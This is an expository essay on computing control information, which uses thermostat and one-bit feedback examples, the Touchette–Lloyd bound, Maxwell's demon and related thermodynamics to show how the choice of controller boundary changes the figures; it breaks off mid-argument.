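# Choosing the boundary between controller and controlled system before measuring control information

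## What has to be chosen before control information can be computed

A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. A sensor measures the air temperature, a switch turns the boiler on when the reading falls below the set value and off when it rises above it, and the boiler heats the room. Control theory, the study of such systems, distinguishes a controller, which selects an action, from a controlled system, which the action changes. Some control theorists use information theory to compute, in bits, how much uncertainty about the room the controller removes and how much information about the room its action carries. The second quantity is control information.

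Neither number can be computed until someone decides what counts as the controller, and in the thermostat example there are at least three options. The controller could be the switch alone, since it opens and closes the circuit, in which case the sensor belongs to the controlled system. It could be the switch and sensor together, which shops sell as a thermostat. Or it could be the whole heating system, including the boiler and radiators, because only the heat reaches the room's air. A boundary assigns every variable to the controller, the controlled system or the rest of the world. A frame is a choice of variables together with a boundary. Authors in neighboring fields call the controller an agent, policy or regulator and the controlled system an environment or plant, but the same word does not always refer to the same parts.

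### Entropy, mutual information, blind and sighted policies

Take a room with four possible temperatures, cold, cool, mild and warm, all equally likely at the outset. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy of the four temperatures is 2 bits. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022) explain entropy with a coin in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and one that always lands heads has none.

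Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears, on average, when one learns the value of a second variable:

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

Suppose the switch is on when the room is cold or cool and off when it is mild or warm. Someone who sees only the switch can narrow the four temperatures to two. This leaves 1 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the switch and the temperature is 1 bit.

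A policy, written p(c|x), is the rule that links the action to the state. Under a blind policy, which engineers call open-loop control, the action is statistically independent of the state, so I(X;C) = 0. Examples are a boiler that runs all day and one that a coin toss turns on. Under a sighted policy, which engineers call closed-loop or feedback control, the action depends on the state. The thermostat's policy is sighted and has I(X;C) = 1 bit.

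### The Touchette–Lloyd model and its bound

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) gives a bound on how much entropy a controller can remove with a given amount of information. Touchette and Lloyd derived it from the conservation of entropy in closed systems and drew on earlier results, including work Lloyd published in 1989. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004), proves the bound differently, using only elementary probability.

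Their model has three variables and one step of time. The controlled system starts in a state X. The controller's state C, which fixes the action, depends on X through p(c|x). The final state X' depends on both, through p(x'|x,c). The joint distribution is therefore

p(x, c, x') = p(x) p(c|x) p(x'|x,c)

and for a blind policy p(c|x) shrinks to p(c). Sensor and actuator do not appear separately. Touchette and Lloyd merge them into the single variable C, which amounts, as they note, to assuming a noiseless link between the two.

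A one-to-one action moves every state to a different state and leaves entropy unchanged. A many-to-one action moves several states to the same one and can lower entropy, while a noisy action can raise it. For simplicity, suppose that heating raises the room's temperature by exactly two steps, on a scale that continues above warm without limit, and that "off" leaves the temperature unchanged. Both actions are then one-to-one. The thermostat heats a cold room to mild and a cool room to warm, and it leaves mild and warm rooms unchanged, so the room ends up mild or warm with equal probability. Its entropy drops from 2 bits to 1, an entropy reduction ΔH = H(X) − H(X') of 1 bit.

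A policy may of course owe its success to actions that would squeeze the possibilities together whoever chose them. To allow for this, Touchette and Lloyd compute a blind baseline, ΔH_blind: the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy achieves from any starting distribution. One fixed action always suffices to reach it, because picking among actions at random only adds uncertainty about the outcome. In the example it is zero, since neither action merges any states. Their bound is

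ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

Each bit of information a controller has about the controlled system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than the best policy that doesn't observe the system. The thermostat meets this bound exactly (1 ≤ 0 + 1). It reduces entropy by one bit using one bit of information, and without observation the reduction would be zero.

The proof in the 2004 paper turns on a change of viewpoint. Take a sighted policy and keep only the occasions on which it chose one particular action, c. On those occasions the starting state follows the narrower distribution

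p(x|c) = p(c|x) p(x) / p(c)

and the action never varies. So this slice of the sighted policy's record looks exactly like the record of a blind policy that always takes action c and happens to start from p(x|c). With the thermostat, the "on" occasions are those of a boiler that someone leaves running in a house whose rooms are only ever cold or cool.

Now the baseline applies. It covers every starting distribution, including this one, so within the slice the entropy can fall by no more than ΔH_blind:

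H(X'|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_blind

The same inequality holds for every action. Averaging over the actions, each weighted by how often the policy takes it, gives

H(X'|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind

The left side is still the uncertainty of someone who knows which action the controller took. A person without that knowledge is on average at least as uncertain, so H(X') ≥ H(X'|C), and therefore

H(X') ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind

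Subtracting both sides from H(X) turns the left into ΔH and leaves H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_blind on the right. The first two terms there are the mutual information, and the bound follows. (The last line of the printed proof has the subscript "closed" on the baseline, a slip for "open".)

The slicing step also explains why the baseline ranges over all starting distributions and not only the actual one. The slices are narrower than the full distribution, and an action may remove more entropy from a slice than from the whole. A baseline computed from the actual start alone would miss such cases, and the inequality would sometimes be false. Including all starting distributions can raise the baseline enough to hide a good deal of real information.

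Slack has two sources. An action may do worse on its slice than the best blind policy does at its best, and the final state may still reveal which action the controller took. The second happens with a weaker boiler that lifts the room by only one step, so that cold becomes cool and cool becomes mild. The room then ends up cool, mild or warm with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, a distribution with 1.5 bits of entropy. The thermostat still gathers 1 bit but now removes only half a bit of entropy. The missing half bit equals the mutual information between X' and C, since someone who finds the room cool can tell that the boiler ran, and someone who finds it warm can tell that it did not.

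### Why agent-foundations researchers want the bound

Read from right to left, the inequality is a tool for inference:

I(X;C) ≥ ΔH − ΔH_blind

When the right side is positive, it is the least control information an observer may infer from behavior, called certified information. The observer needs to know the controlled system's distribution before and after the controller acts, and the effects of the available actions, but does not need to watch the controller choose among them.

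That appeals to people who work on agent foundations, a part of AI safety research that looks for mathematical definitions of agents, goals and optimization. Training produces AI systems whose internal workings nobody specified, and one worry is that such a system may contain an optimizer with its own objective. *Defining agents*, a page from a wiki on these problems, sets the goal of finding a formal criterion for whether a system is or contains an agent, and for where in the system the agent is. Because successful agents are optimizers, the page proposes starting with ways to detect optimization.

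The theorem researchers in this field most want is much stronger than Touchette and Lloyd's. It would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process (johnswentworth, 2022, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*). The researcher Thomas Kwa had offered a prize for a proof, but none existed when the post was written.

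The Touchette–Lloyd bound has the same form but a much weaker conclusion. If a controller leaves less entropy than any blind policy could, the bound implies that the controller's state carries information about the system. But mutual information is only a correlation. A thermostat has 1 bit of it, yet contains no search and hardly a model. Mutual information also doesn't imply that entropy falls. If the switch is wired the wrong way round, so that the boiler runs when the room is mild or warm, the action still carries 1 bit about the room, but the four starting temperatures lead to four different final temperatures and entropy is not reduced. The bound is best regarded as a first filter. Applying it to a trained network also requires choosing which of the network's activations, outputs and surroundings count as C and which as X.

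### Low entropy and reaching a goal

A room that is always freezing and a room that is always comfortable both have zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy, and claim only that the ability to limit it is necessary.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) represents the goal as a probability distribution M that gives more weight to better outcomes. It scores an outcome x' by −log₂ M(x'), the number of bits that a code built for M would use to describe it, so lower scores are better. The average score is the entropy of the outcome plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the actual distribution departs from M.

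Suppose M assigns probability ½ to mild, ¼ to cool, and ⅛ each to cold and warm. Without heating, the four temperatures stay equally likely and the average score is 2.25 bits, of which 2 are entropy. A room that is always mild scores 1. A room that is always cold scores 3, which is worse than no control, even though its entropy is zero. The thermostat leaves the room mild or warm and scores 2, so it removes one bit of entropy but improves the average score by only a quarter of a bit.

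If we measured the gain in this score instead of entropy, the bound would no longer be useful. A policy's expected gain is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action. Some pair has the largest gain, and a blind policy that always starts from that state and takes that action does at least as well as any sighted one. If the baseline ranges over all starting distributions, no policy could beat it. Entropy avoids this problem because it is a property of the whole distribution, not an average of fixed scores for single cases. Touchette and Lloyd treat entropy as one criterion among several, and mention that an engineer who wants to mix or destabilize something would want to raise it.

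### Choices the formula takes as given

The proof holds for any frame, so it offers no help in picking one. Several decisions come before the first logarithm.

The first choice is which variables to measure and how finely to divide them. Suppose a room's temperature starts anywhere in an 8-degree range and ends in a 2-degree range. In 1-degree bins the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1, and in half-degree bins from 4 to 2, so the reduction is 2 bits either way. In 4-degree bins the reduction is 1 bit if the final range lies inside one bin and zero if it straddles an edge evenly. Coarse bins can also add entropy. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the coarse-grained entropy of a system usually rises with time even without noise, because a finite partition blurs the way nearby trajectories separate. The chosen variables need not describe everything the controller acts on. Lozano-Durán and Arranz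 describe a wing section with pressure probes and an air jet on its surface. The full state is the velocity and pressure of all the air around the wing, but they would have the controller steer the drag.

The start and end times matter as much. Suppose a coin toss at midnight decides whether a boiler runs for the whole day. If measurement starts at midnight, the boiler's state carries no information about the room. By noon a running boiler has warmed the room, so the mutual information measured from then can approach 1 bit even though there is no sensor. Touchette and Lloyd met this difficulty when they tried to extend the bound to continuous time. They condition every term on the controller's past actions, so that only newly gathered information counts.

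The choice of end time matters just as much in their simulation of the logistic map, a simple equation whose solutions are chaotic. Small adjustments of a parameter held the map near an unstable point from step 50 to step 150, and the instability returned as soon as the adjustments stopped. The measured entropy reduction is therefore large if the end time is step 150, but almost zero if it is late enough. During the controlled period, the entropy hardly changes from one step to the next. Without control, it would grow by about 0.59 bits per step near that point, so Touchette and Lloyd take the blind baseline to be negative there, and holding the entropy constant from one step to the next implies at least about 0.59 bits of control information.

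The starting distribution also has to be chosen. In a hard winter, the room might only ever start cold or cool. The switch is then always on, so its position carries no information, and the two starting temperatures become two other distinct temperatures with no loss of entropy. Every quantity in the formula has the same value for this thermostat as for a boiler that is always on.

The analyst also has to list the available actions, including those the controller never uses. If we add a third action to the thermostat's two, opening the windows until the room matches the street, that action brings every starting temperature to the same final one. The blind baseline then rises from zero to at least 2 bits, so the thermostat's 1-bit reduction no longer shows that it used any information, even though it never opens the windows.

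The boundary still has to be chosen, and the three answers about the thermostat depend on that choice. In this example, the boiler has a faulty relay, so one time in ten it does the opposite of what the switch calls for. Everything else is as before. Every row of the table describes this same apparatus, and all figures are in bits.

| Controller, and its action | Controlled system | I(X;C) | ΔH | Blind baseline | Certified |
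|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch; its position | Sensor reading, below or above the set value | 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | none |
| Switch and sensor; the switch position | Room temperature | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Whole heating system; heat delivered | Room temperature | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

Moving the boiler inside the controller roughly halves the control information, because the relay's errors now affect how the action depends on the room rather than how the room responds to the action. Moving the sensor outside the controller raises the entropy reduction but eliminates the certificate. The reading has only two values, and running the boiler all the time makes almost every reading "above", so a blind policy does about as well as the switch.

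All three rows satisfy the bound, but the bound provides no way to rank them. Some researchers would use the statistics of the variables to choose the boundary, for instance by placing it at a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on its two sides independent of each other. The one-bit feedback device that Touchette and Lloyd use as their running example has few enough variables to try every possible boundary.

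## A one-bit feedback controller measured under five boundaries

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate their theory with a feedback controller made of two bits and two logic gates. The bit to be controlled, X, starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The other bit is a register that starts at 0. Both gates are controlled-NOT gates, each of which flips a target bit if a second bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

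The sensor gate acts first. It flips the register if X is 1, so the register becomes a copy of X. The actuator gate then flips X if the register is 1. An X that started at 0 stays there, and an X that started at 1 flips to 0. So X always ends at 0, and the register ends with the value X had at the start. With the pair written as (X, register), the run is

(x, 0) → (x, x) → (0, x)

Touchette and Lloyd count X as the controlled system and the register as the controller. The entropy of X falls by 1 bit, no blind policy could lower it, and the register holds 1 bit of information about X, so their bound holds with equality. Because only two bits are involved, it is easy to repeat the calculation with the boundary somewhere else. The first row of the table is theirs, and the other four apply the same formulas to the same device. The symbol ⊕ means addition without carrying, so X ⊕ register is 0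 when the two bits agree and 1 when they differ. The on/off switch determines whether the device runs, and it is on. All figures are in bits.

| Controlled system | Controller | ΔH | Blind baseline | Control information | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Register | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X and register together | On/off switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Register | X | −1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| X, with sensor and register as part of what "on" does | On/off switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
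| X ⊕ register, during the actuator step only | Register | −1 | 0 | 0 | none |

### Where the bit goes

The pair of X and register starts in (0, 0) or (1, 0) with equal probability and ends in (0, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit both before and after. The device has moved the uncertainty from X to the register, and the first row shows an entropy reduction only because it omits the register's entropy.

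If we count only the register, it gains the bit that X lost. In that row, X is the controller and acts blindly, like a coin toss that decides whether to flip a bit that was certain to be 0. The control information is zero because the blank register has no uncertainty for X to carry information about.

The sealed-device row is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer control information from behavior. The entropy reduction is the same as in the first row, but the bit has moved from the information column to the baseline column. An observer who sees only a box with a switch finds that "on" sends both values of X to 0. Touchette and Lloyd remark that an action of this kind would need no information to force X to 0, and under this boundary, switching on their own feedback controller is such an action. The baseline and the information add up to 1 in both rows, so the inequality holds with equality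 in both. The rows differ in whether the copying counts as something the controller does or as part of how the system responds.

The entropy rises in the last row because the coordinates have changed. X ⊕ register is the error in the register's record of X. Just after the sensor step, the record is always right. The actuator then changes X but not the record, which is now wrong half the time, so the entropy of the error rises from 0 to 1 bit. Engineers routinely describe a system by the difference between a reading and the true value. The new description loses no information, because the error and the register together determine X.

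Touchette and Lloyd also consider a sensor that errs with probability e. The register then gathers H(C) − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e, and the entropy of X falls by H(X) − H(e). With a fair X and an error rate of 10%, both figures are 0.53 bits. If X is 1 only a quarter of the time, the register gathers 0.41 bits and the entropy of X falls by 0.34. A sensor that is always wrong removes as much entropy as a perfect one, because X then always ends at 1. For the sealed device, the sensor's errors are part of the dynamics, and a 10% error rate lowers the blind baseline from 1 bit to 0.53.

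### Maxwell's demon

James Clerk Maxwell posed the physical version of this puzzle in 1867. He imagined a box of gas divided by a wall with a tiny door, operated by a small being later called Maxwell's demon. The demon opens the door to molecules arriving from the left and shuts it against those arriving from the right, until all the gas is on the right. The gas can then push a piston as it expands back into the whole box. The demon has turned heat into work and lowered the entropy of the gas, apparently without raising entropy anywhere else. This would violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system cannot fall.

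The gas corresponds to X and the demon's memory to the register. Touchette and Lloyd convert their bound into units of heat by multiplying each bit by k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. One bit about the gas then lets the demon extract at most k_B T ln 2 more heat than a blind device could, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. They add that physics is needed only for the conversion into heat, not for the bound itself.

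The same boundaries also apply to Maxwell's demon. The entropy of the gas alone falls, but the combined entropy of the gas and the demon's memory does not. A physicist who had never heard of the demon might describe the wall as a one-way valve, which corresponds to drawing the boundary around the sealed device.

### The closed-system identity

Touchette and Lloyd's paper of 2000 reduces the bookkeeping to one line. Let B stand for everything except X: the controller, plus as much of the surroundings as it takes to make the whole closed. In a closed system every joint state leads to a different joint state, so the joint entropy cannot change:

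H(X,B) = H(X',B')

The joint entropy of two variables is the sum of their separate entropies minus their mutual information, since the sum alone would count the shared part twice. Applying this on both sides gives

H(X) + H(B) − I(X;B) = H(X') + H(B') − I(X';B')

and moving terms across gives the identity:

ΔH = [H(B') − H(B)] + I(X;B) − I(X';B')

So X can lose entropy only if B gains entropy or if the two lose some of their correlation.

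In the one-bit device, B is the register. If the measured interval starts before the sensor step, the register's entropy rises from 0 bits to 1 and the correlation is 0 at both ends, so the identity becomes 1 = 1 + 0 − 0 and the bit counts as exported entropy. If the interval starts after the sensor step, the register's entropy stays at 1 bit while the correlation falls from 1 bit to 0, so the identity becomes 1 = 0 + 1 − 0 and the same bit counts as information used.

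To prove the Touchette–Lloyd bound from the identity, one must also show that the bracket and the last term together cannot exceed the blind baseline when the controller is correlated with X. The 2004 proof shows this.

The surroundings of a real controller are rarely known in full, so Touchette and Lloyd add ancillary variables until the system is mathematically closed. They stress that these variables need have no physical significance. For the sealed device, the added variable must hold the old value of X. The register inside the device does this, but the algebra works equally well with an invented bit. Every boundary can be completed this way, so the identity holds for all of them and gives no reason to prefer one.

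### Landauer's principle and the second run

The device needs a blank register to work on a second bit. Suppose the register still holds the first bit's value, x₁, when a fresh random bit x₂ arrives. The sensor changes the register to x₁ ⊕ x₂, and the actuator then changes the fresh bit to x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is x₁. Since x₁ is also random, the fresh bit's entropy has not fallen. The control information is zero because x₁ ⊕ x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x₂ is.

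Blanking the memory erases a bit. By Landauer's principle, as stated in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012), erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy. Erasure sends 0 and 1 to the same state, and a closed system cannot merge states, so the missing bit must pass to the surroundings, usually as heat. Charles Bennett pointed out in 1982 that this requirement prevents the demon from violating the second law. A demon that works in cycles must clear its memory in every cycle, which takes at least as much energy as it gained by using the information.

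The work needed to erase a memory depends on what other information is available. Wojciech Zurek proposed that the demon compress its record before erasing it, so that the work depends on the length of the compressed record rather than the number of bits stored. If a copy of the memory's contents exists elsewhere, the memory can be cleared without work. In the one-bit device, a spare copy of x₁ could drive another controlled-NOT gate that flips the register back to 0 without work. The spare copy would then need erasing, and the work to erase it is counted only if the copy lies inside the boundary.

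For blind control, the principle follows from the identity. If X and B start out uncorrelated, then I(X;B) = 0, and since I(X';B') is never negative, B must gain at least as much entropy as X loses. The sealed device's switch is independent of X, so something outside X must have gained a bit. This is a useful sign that the account is missing an item, but it does not make the boundary wrong. If a hidden mechanism blanks the register between runs, the box is a perfectly reliable eraser, and the register's only effect outside the box is a little heat. Without such a mechanism, "on" no longer sends X to 0 in the second run and the box seems to have a memory, which gives the observer a good reason to redraw the boundary.

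Cao and Feito distinguish two points of view in this literature. From the point of view of the controlled system, the controller is an external agent whose actions matter but whose internal state does not. They place their own work and Touchette and Lloyd's in this category. Zurek's work takes the point of view of the system and controller together. Cao and Feito listed as an open problem how exactly the two points of view are related when a controller acts repeatedly before the system has settled.

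Two analysts who both leave the controller outside the boundary can still disagree about when the entropy falls. Cao and Feito average the entropy of the system over the actions taken, which gives H(X|C). By that measure, the one-bit device's entropy reduction is complete as soon as the sensor has copied X, before the actuator acts. Touchette and Lloyd use the entropy for someone who does not know the controller's state, which doesn't fall until the actuator step. Their reason, a good one for control, is that an observer can learn a great deal about a system without moving it.

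### The do-divergence bound

Some readers find Landauer's argument unsatisfying because it assumes the second law and then derives how much heat erasure must release to keep the law true. John Earman and John Norton made this complaint in 1999. The blog post *Do-Divergence* repeats it and offers a theorem that assumes no thermodynamics. The post also replaces the demon's memory with observations O, actions A and an outcome X', which are closer to the terms used for an agent.

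The theorem compares two distributions of the outcome. P is what the demon achieves. Q is what would happen if the demon opened and shut the door just as often but chose its actions without regard to its observations. (The "do" comes from the notation for causal interventions, in which someone sets a variable by hand.) The bound limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P, the same measure of departure that entered the description-length score for goals:

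D(P ‖ Q) ≤ I(A;O)

The joint distributions of observations, actions and outcomes in the two cases differ only in the link between observation and action, so their divergence is exactly the mutual information I(A;O). Looking only at the outcome discards detail, which cannot increase the divergence.

With n molecules, a demon that works the door blindly leaves each one equally likely to be on either side, while a perfect demon puts them all on the right. The divergence between these two distributions is n bits, so the demon's actions must carry at least n bits about its observations. In the one-bit device, blind flipping leaves X random and the real run leaves it at 0, so the divergence is 1 bit and the device again meets the limit exactly.

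Touchette and Lloyd's bound compares a controller with the best possible blind policy, whereas the bound in *Do-Divergence* compares it with a blind version of itself. The thermostat lost its certificate because of the unused option of opening the windows, but its do-divergence is still 1 bit, because a blind version of that thermostat would never open the windows either. The miswired thermostat removes no entropy but also scores 1 bit, because its final temperatures still differ from those random switching would produce. So the do-divergence detects the use of information even where control fails, provided the observer knows how often the controller takes each action.

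The newer theorem still depends on the choice of boundary because, as with the older one, someone must specify which variables are observations, which are actions and which are outcomes. For the sealed device, the only action is "on", so a blind version of the switch behaves exactly like the original and the divergence is zero. Of the five boundaries in the table, only the first gives a positive divergence.

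### Two coupled subsystems

A governor on an engine does not measure, stop and then act. It does both all the time, and so do molecules in cells. Horowitz and Esposito (2014), in *Thermodynamics with continuous information flow*, extended the bookkeeping to such cases. They take two coupled parts, here X and C, and split the rate of change of their mutual information into İ_X, the share due to changes in X, and İ_C, the share due to changes in C. Each part then has a second law of its own. For X it reads

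dH(X)/dt + (entropy flow into X's surroundings) − İ_X ≥ 0

with the corresponding line for C. Someone who watches X alone and leaves out the last term may find a negative total, which looks like a breach of the second law. Adding the two lines for a cycle that starts and ends without correlation makes the information terms cancel. As Horowitz and Esposito put it, an information engine enclosed together with its memory reduces to a standard thermodynamic engine.

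The one-bit device fits this scheme if its gates run without friction. In the sensor step, the register gains 1 bit of entropy and creates 1 bit of mutual information, so the balance is zero. In the actuator step, X loses 1 bit of entropy and uses up the mutual information, so the balance is again zero.

The scheme's one condition on the boundary is that the two parts never change at the same moment, which *Geometric decomposition of information flow* (2025) writes as a transition rate of zero for any jump that alters both. In the one-bit device, the sensor changes only the register and the actuator changes only X, so X and the register satisfy the condition. If the device is instead described by the register and the error, X ⊕ register, the sensor step swaps the two values and can change both at once. Pairing X with the error fails in the same way at the actuator step. Only the original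 pair of the three possible pairs of bits satisfies the condition, which rules out the coordinates in the table's last row as a description of the whole run.

This condition is the closest the thermodynamics comes to selecting a frame, but it does not settle which of the two bits is the controller, or whether to count both together. For many physical systems it is also only an approximation, which *Information thermodynamics* (2024) justifies on the ground that double jumps are much rarer than single ones. Some devices that people call Maxwell's demons do not satisfy it at all. Horowitz and Esposito mention a model by Mandal and Jarzynski that produces work by using up a low-entropy memory, with no significant role for mutual information. *Stochastic thermodynamics of bipartite systems* (2014) draws a parallel between such a model, whose entropy reservoir is a tape of bits, and a two-part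 system whose second part serves as the reservoir. The one-bit device can be described as either kind, depending on whether the analysis starts before the sensor step, when the register is a blank tape, or after it.

Once the boundary is drawn, the information flows can show which side is the controller. Horowitz and Esposito study a model of two quantum dots, tiny traps that each hold at most one electron. The upper dot exchanges electrons with a cold lead and the lower dot with two warmer leads, and an electron in one dot means it takes more energy to add one to the other. When the upper dot switches much faster, it tracks the lower one, and the information it generates can help drive electrons through the lower dot against the voltage. When the lower dot is faster, it can become the source of information, which the upper dot uses to cool its own lead. The controller is then the lower dot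 instead of the upper one, although the boundary is the same. From outside, the first arrangement is an ordinary thermoelectric device that runs on heat flowing from warm to cold. Horowitz and Esposito also concede that there is no unique way to divide the total energy between two coupled parts, and so no unique figure for the work one does on the other, although they expect each physical situation to suggest an interesting choice.

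Information can flow without anything using it, as it does between the two coupled beads in *Inertia-Driven Information Flow and Symmetry Breaking in a Nonequilibrium Two-Bead System* (2026). *Geometric decomposition of information flow for overdamped Langevin systems and optimal transport* (2025) separates flows that accompany changing correlations, as when a demon measures and then acts, from flows that maintain a steady correlation, as in a device that runs continuously.

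In *Hunting for Maxwell's Demon in the Wild*, du Buisson, Ehrich and colleagues (2025) test whether kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along filaments in the cell, works as a demon. They treat kinesin as the controller and its cargo as the controlled system. They call the system a demon if heat flows from the surroundings into one of the two parts, and a conventional engine otherwise. No experiment had yet tracked motor and cargo at once, so they derived an estimator that needs only measurements of the cargo. It compares the cargo's mean squared movement over short intervals when the motor is running and when it has no net drive. If the movement is smaller with the motor running, heat is flowing in. In their simulations, kinesin was a conventional engine under ordinary thermal noise and became a demon when extra noise on the cargo was about as strong as the thermal noise.

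This is a real finding about a physical system, and it could have come out the other way. But the system had already been divided into motor and cargo, based on what biochemists knew about the molecules. Leighton (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be a Maxwell Demon?*, likewise starts from a given list of parts that exchange heat with their surroundings independently, and calls the whole a demon if heat flows into at least one of them. Stricter definitions also require that the parts exchange no energy with each other, either on average or at any moment. Even under the looser definition, demons are rare in large random systems. The probability is one half for two parts but around one in a million for six binary parts. Leighton concludes that a large demon must be the product of some kind of selection.

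With two parts, then, the demon label is little evidence of design, because a random pair meets the definition half the time. The label also depends on how finely one divides the system. The heat flowing into a group of parts is the sum of the flows into its members, so merging parts can hide a demon but never create one. If a part that absorbs heat is grouped with a neighbor that gives off more, the group counts as an ordinary dissipative component, even though every flow in the system is unchanged.

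## A guessing game in which the boundary decides how much information is inferred

The one-bit device meets the Touchette–Lloyd bound exactly, so an observer who draws the right boundary around it can infer all the information it uses. Most controllers do not meet the bound exactly, and a small guessing game illustrates how much an observer can miss.

A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random. A player, who may have seen part of the string, enters a guess. If the guess is correct, the computer changes the string to 00000. Otherwise, the string stays the same. The string is the controlled system, and the guess is the controller's action.

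A guess can merge only two strings, the guessed string and 00000. A blind player therefore does best when those two are the only possible strings and are equally likely. The guess then removes 1 bit, which is the blind baseline. When all 32 strings are equally likely, always guessing 11111 removes only 0.06 bits.

The player now reads some of the bits, starting from the left, and fills in the rest of the guess with 1s. The figures in the table are in bits. The last column gives the most that an observer could certify by choosing which strings the computer picks from.

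| Bits read | Entropy left | ΔH | Certified, all 32 strings | Certified, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | none | none |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | none | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | none | 1.32 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | none | 2.17 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

A player who reads four bits guesses correctly whenever the string ends in 1. The final string is then 00000 with probability 17/32 and each of 15 others with probability 1/32, so its entropy is 2.83 bits. The observer can certify 5 − 2.83 − 1 = 1.17 bits, although the guess carries 4 bits. The observer can't certify any information if the player reads three bits or fewer.

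The observer can infer more information by changing the set of starting strings. If the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1, the four-bit reader is always right and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so the certificate rises to 3. Adding 00000 to the possible strings gives the 3.09 in the table. The observer can also tighten the inference by replacing the final entropy with H(X'|C), the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the guess. For the four-bit reader and all 32 strings, H(X'|C) is 0.94 bits, and the certificate becomes 3.06. But this requires a record of the guesses, and an observer who has one can probably compute the control information directly.

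### Moving the reader into the controlled system

Suppose the computer's keypad reads and enters the first four bits itself, so the player only has to press the last key. A player who always presses 1 then changes the string exactly as the four-bit reader did. The controller is now whatever chooses the last key, and the reading is part of the controlled system's dynamics.

With this keypad, pressing 1 sends the 16 strings that end in 1, and 00000 itself, to 00000. If those 17 strings are equally likely at the start, a blind player removes log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, which becomes the new blind baseline. The observed reduction of 2.17 bits is well below this. No other starting distribution helps, because this player can remove at most 4.09 bits. The reduction therefore no longer certifies that the player used information, which is correct for this boundary because someone who always presses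 1 uses none. The same change occurred when the on/off switch became the controller of the one-bit device.

A player who sees the fifth bit and presses the matching key removes all 5 bits of entropy. The player uses 1 bit of information, of which the observer can then certify 0.91 bits. So the bound still works well with the new boundary, but it applies to a much smaller controller.

The loss is greater in a harsher version of the game, in which a wrong guess replaces the string with one drawn at random from the 31 strings other than 00000. Blind guessing can no longer lower the entropy from any starting distribution, so the baseline is zero. If the computer picks only from strings that end in 1, the four-bit reader removes 4 bits of entropy and the observer can certify all 4. If the keypad does the reading instead, the baseline is 4 bits and the observer can certify none.

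In this version, the inequality can also fail if the baseline covers only the start that the controller faced. Suppose the string is either 01010 or 10101, with equal probability, and the player sees which. The player uses 1 bit and removes 1 bit. A blind player facing the same two strings guesses wrong half the time and scatters the string, leaving 3.48 bits where there was 1, a reduction of −2.48. With a baseline that covers only this start, the inequality would be 1 ≤ −2.48 + 1, which is false. Covering all starts raises the baseline to 0, and the inequality holds as 1 ≤ 0 + 1.

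### How many bits one observed bit can unlock

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. If optimization means entropy reduction, the answer depends on which blind policy is used for comparison.

Measured against the Touchette–Lloyd baseline, a player gains at most one bit per observed bit. Compared with a blind player who faces the same start, however, the player in the last example gained 3.48 bits from a single observed bit. With strings of n bits, this gain is about 1 + n/2, so it has no upper limit. In the original game, the first bit read lowers the final entropy by 0.09 bits and the fifth lowers it by 2.83. The early bits help little by themselves because the guess is still almost certain to be wrong.

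Both comparisons are valid. An engineer deciding whether to buy a sensor knows roughly which conditions the controller will face and should compare policies under those conditions. An observer who wants to infer information from a fall in entropy needs the more demanding baseline, because the inference can fail without it.

The do-divergence, which compares a policy with a blind version of itself, does not need that baseline. For the four-bit reader in the original game, it gives a lower limit of 1.64 bits when all 32 strings are possible and the full 4 bits when the string always ends in 1. When the keypad does the reading, it gives zero.

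### Replacing low entropy with a goal

*Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, a call for applicants to work on the mathematics of agents, lists extending the bound to several time steps or to changes in utility as a possible project. A theorem from August 2026 comes close to the extension to utility for a single time step, replacing entropy with the distance from a goal.

The goal is a distribution over outcomes. The loss of a policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the one the policy produces, averaged over the states that the policy faces. When the goal is simply to succeed, this becomes

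loss = average over x of −log₂ P(success | x)

A policy that always succeeds has zero loss. One that succeeds half the time in every state has a loss of 1 bit, and one that never succeeds in some state has infinite loss, however well it does in the others. The goal can also be a high-entropy distribution. A good poker player, for example, has to mix raising, calling and folding, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing.

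The analyst then states what a baseline policy may see. In the simplest case it sees nothing, but it may see part of what the real policy sees. The theorem compares the real policy with a blurred version of itself, which takes each action just as often for any given baseline observation but cannot react to anything else. In words, the main inequality is

(blurred policy's loss) − (real policy's loss) ≤ (information in the action beyond what the baseline sees) + (a correction)

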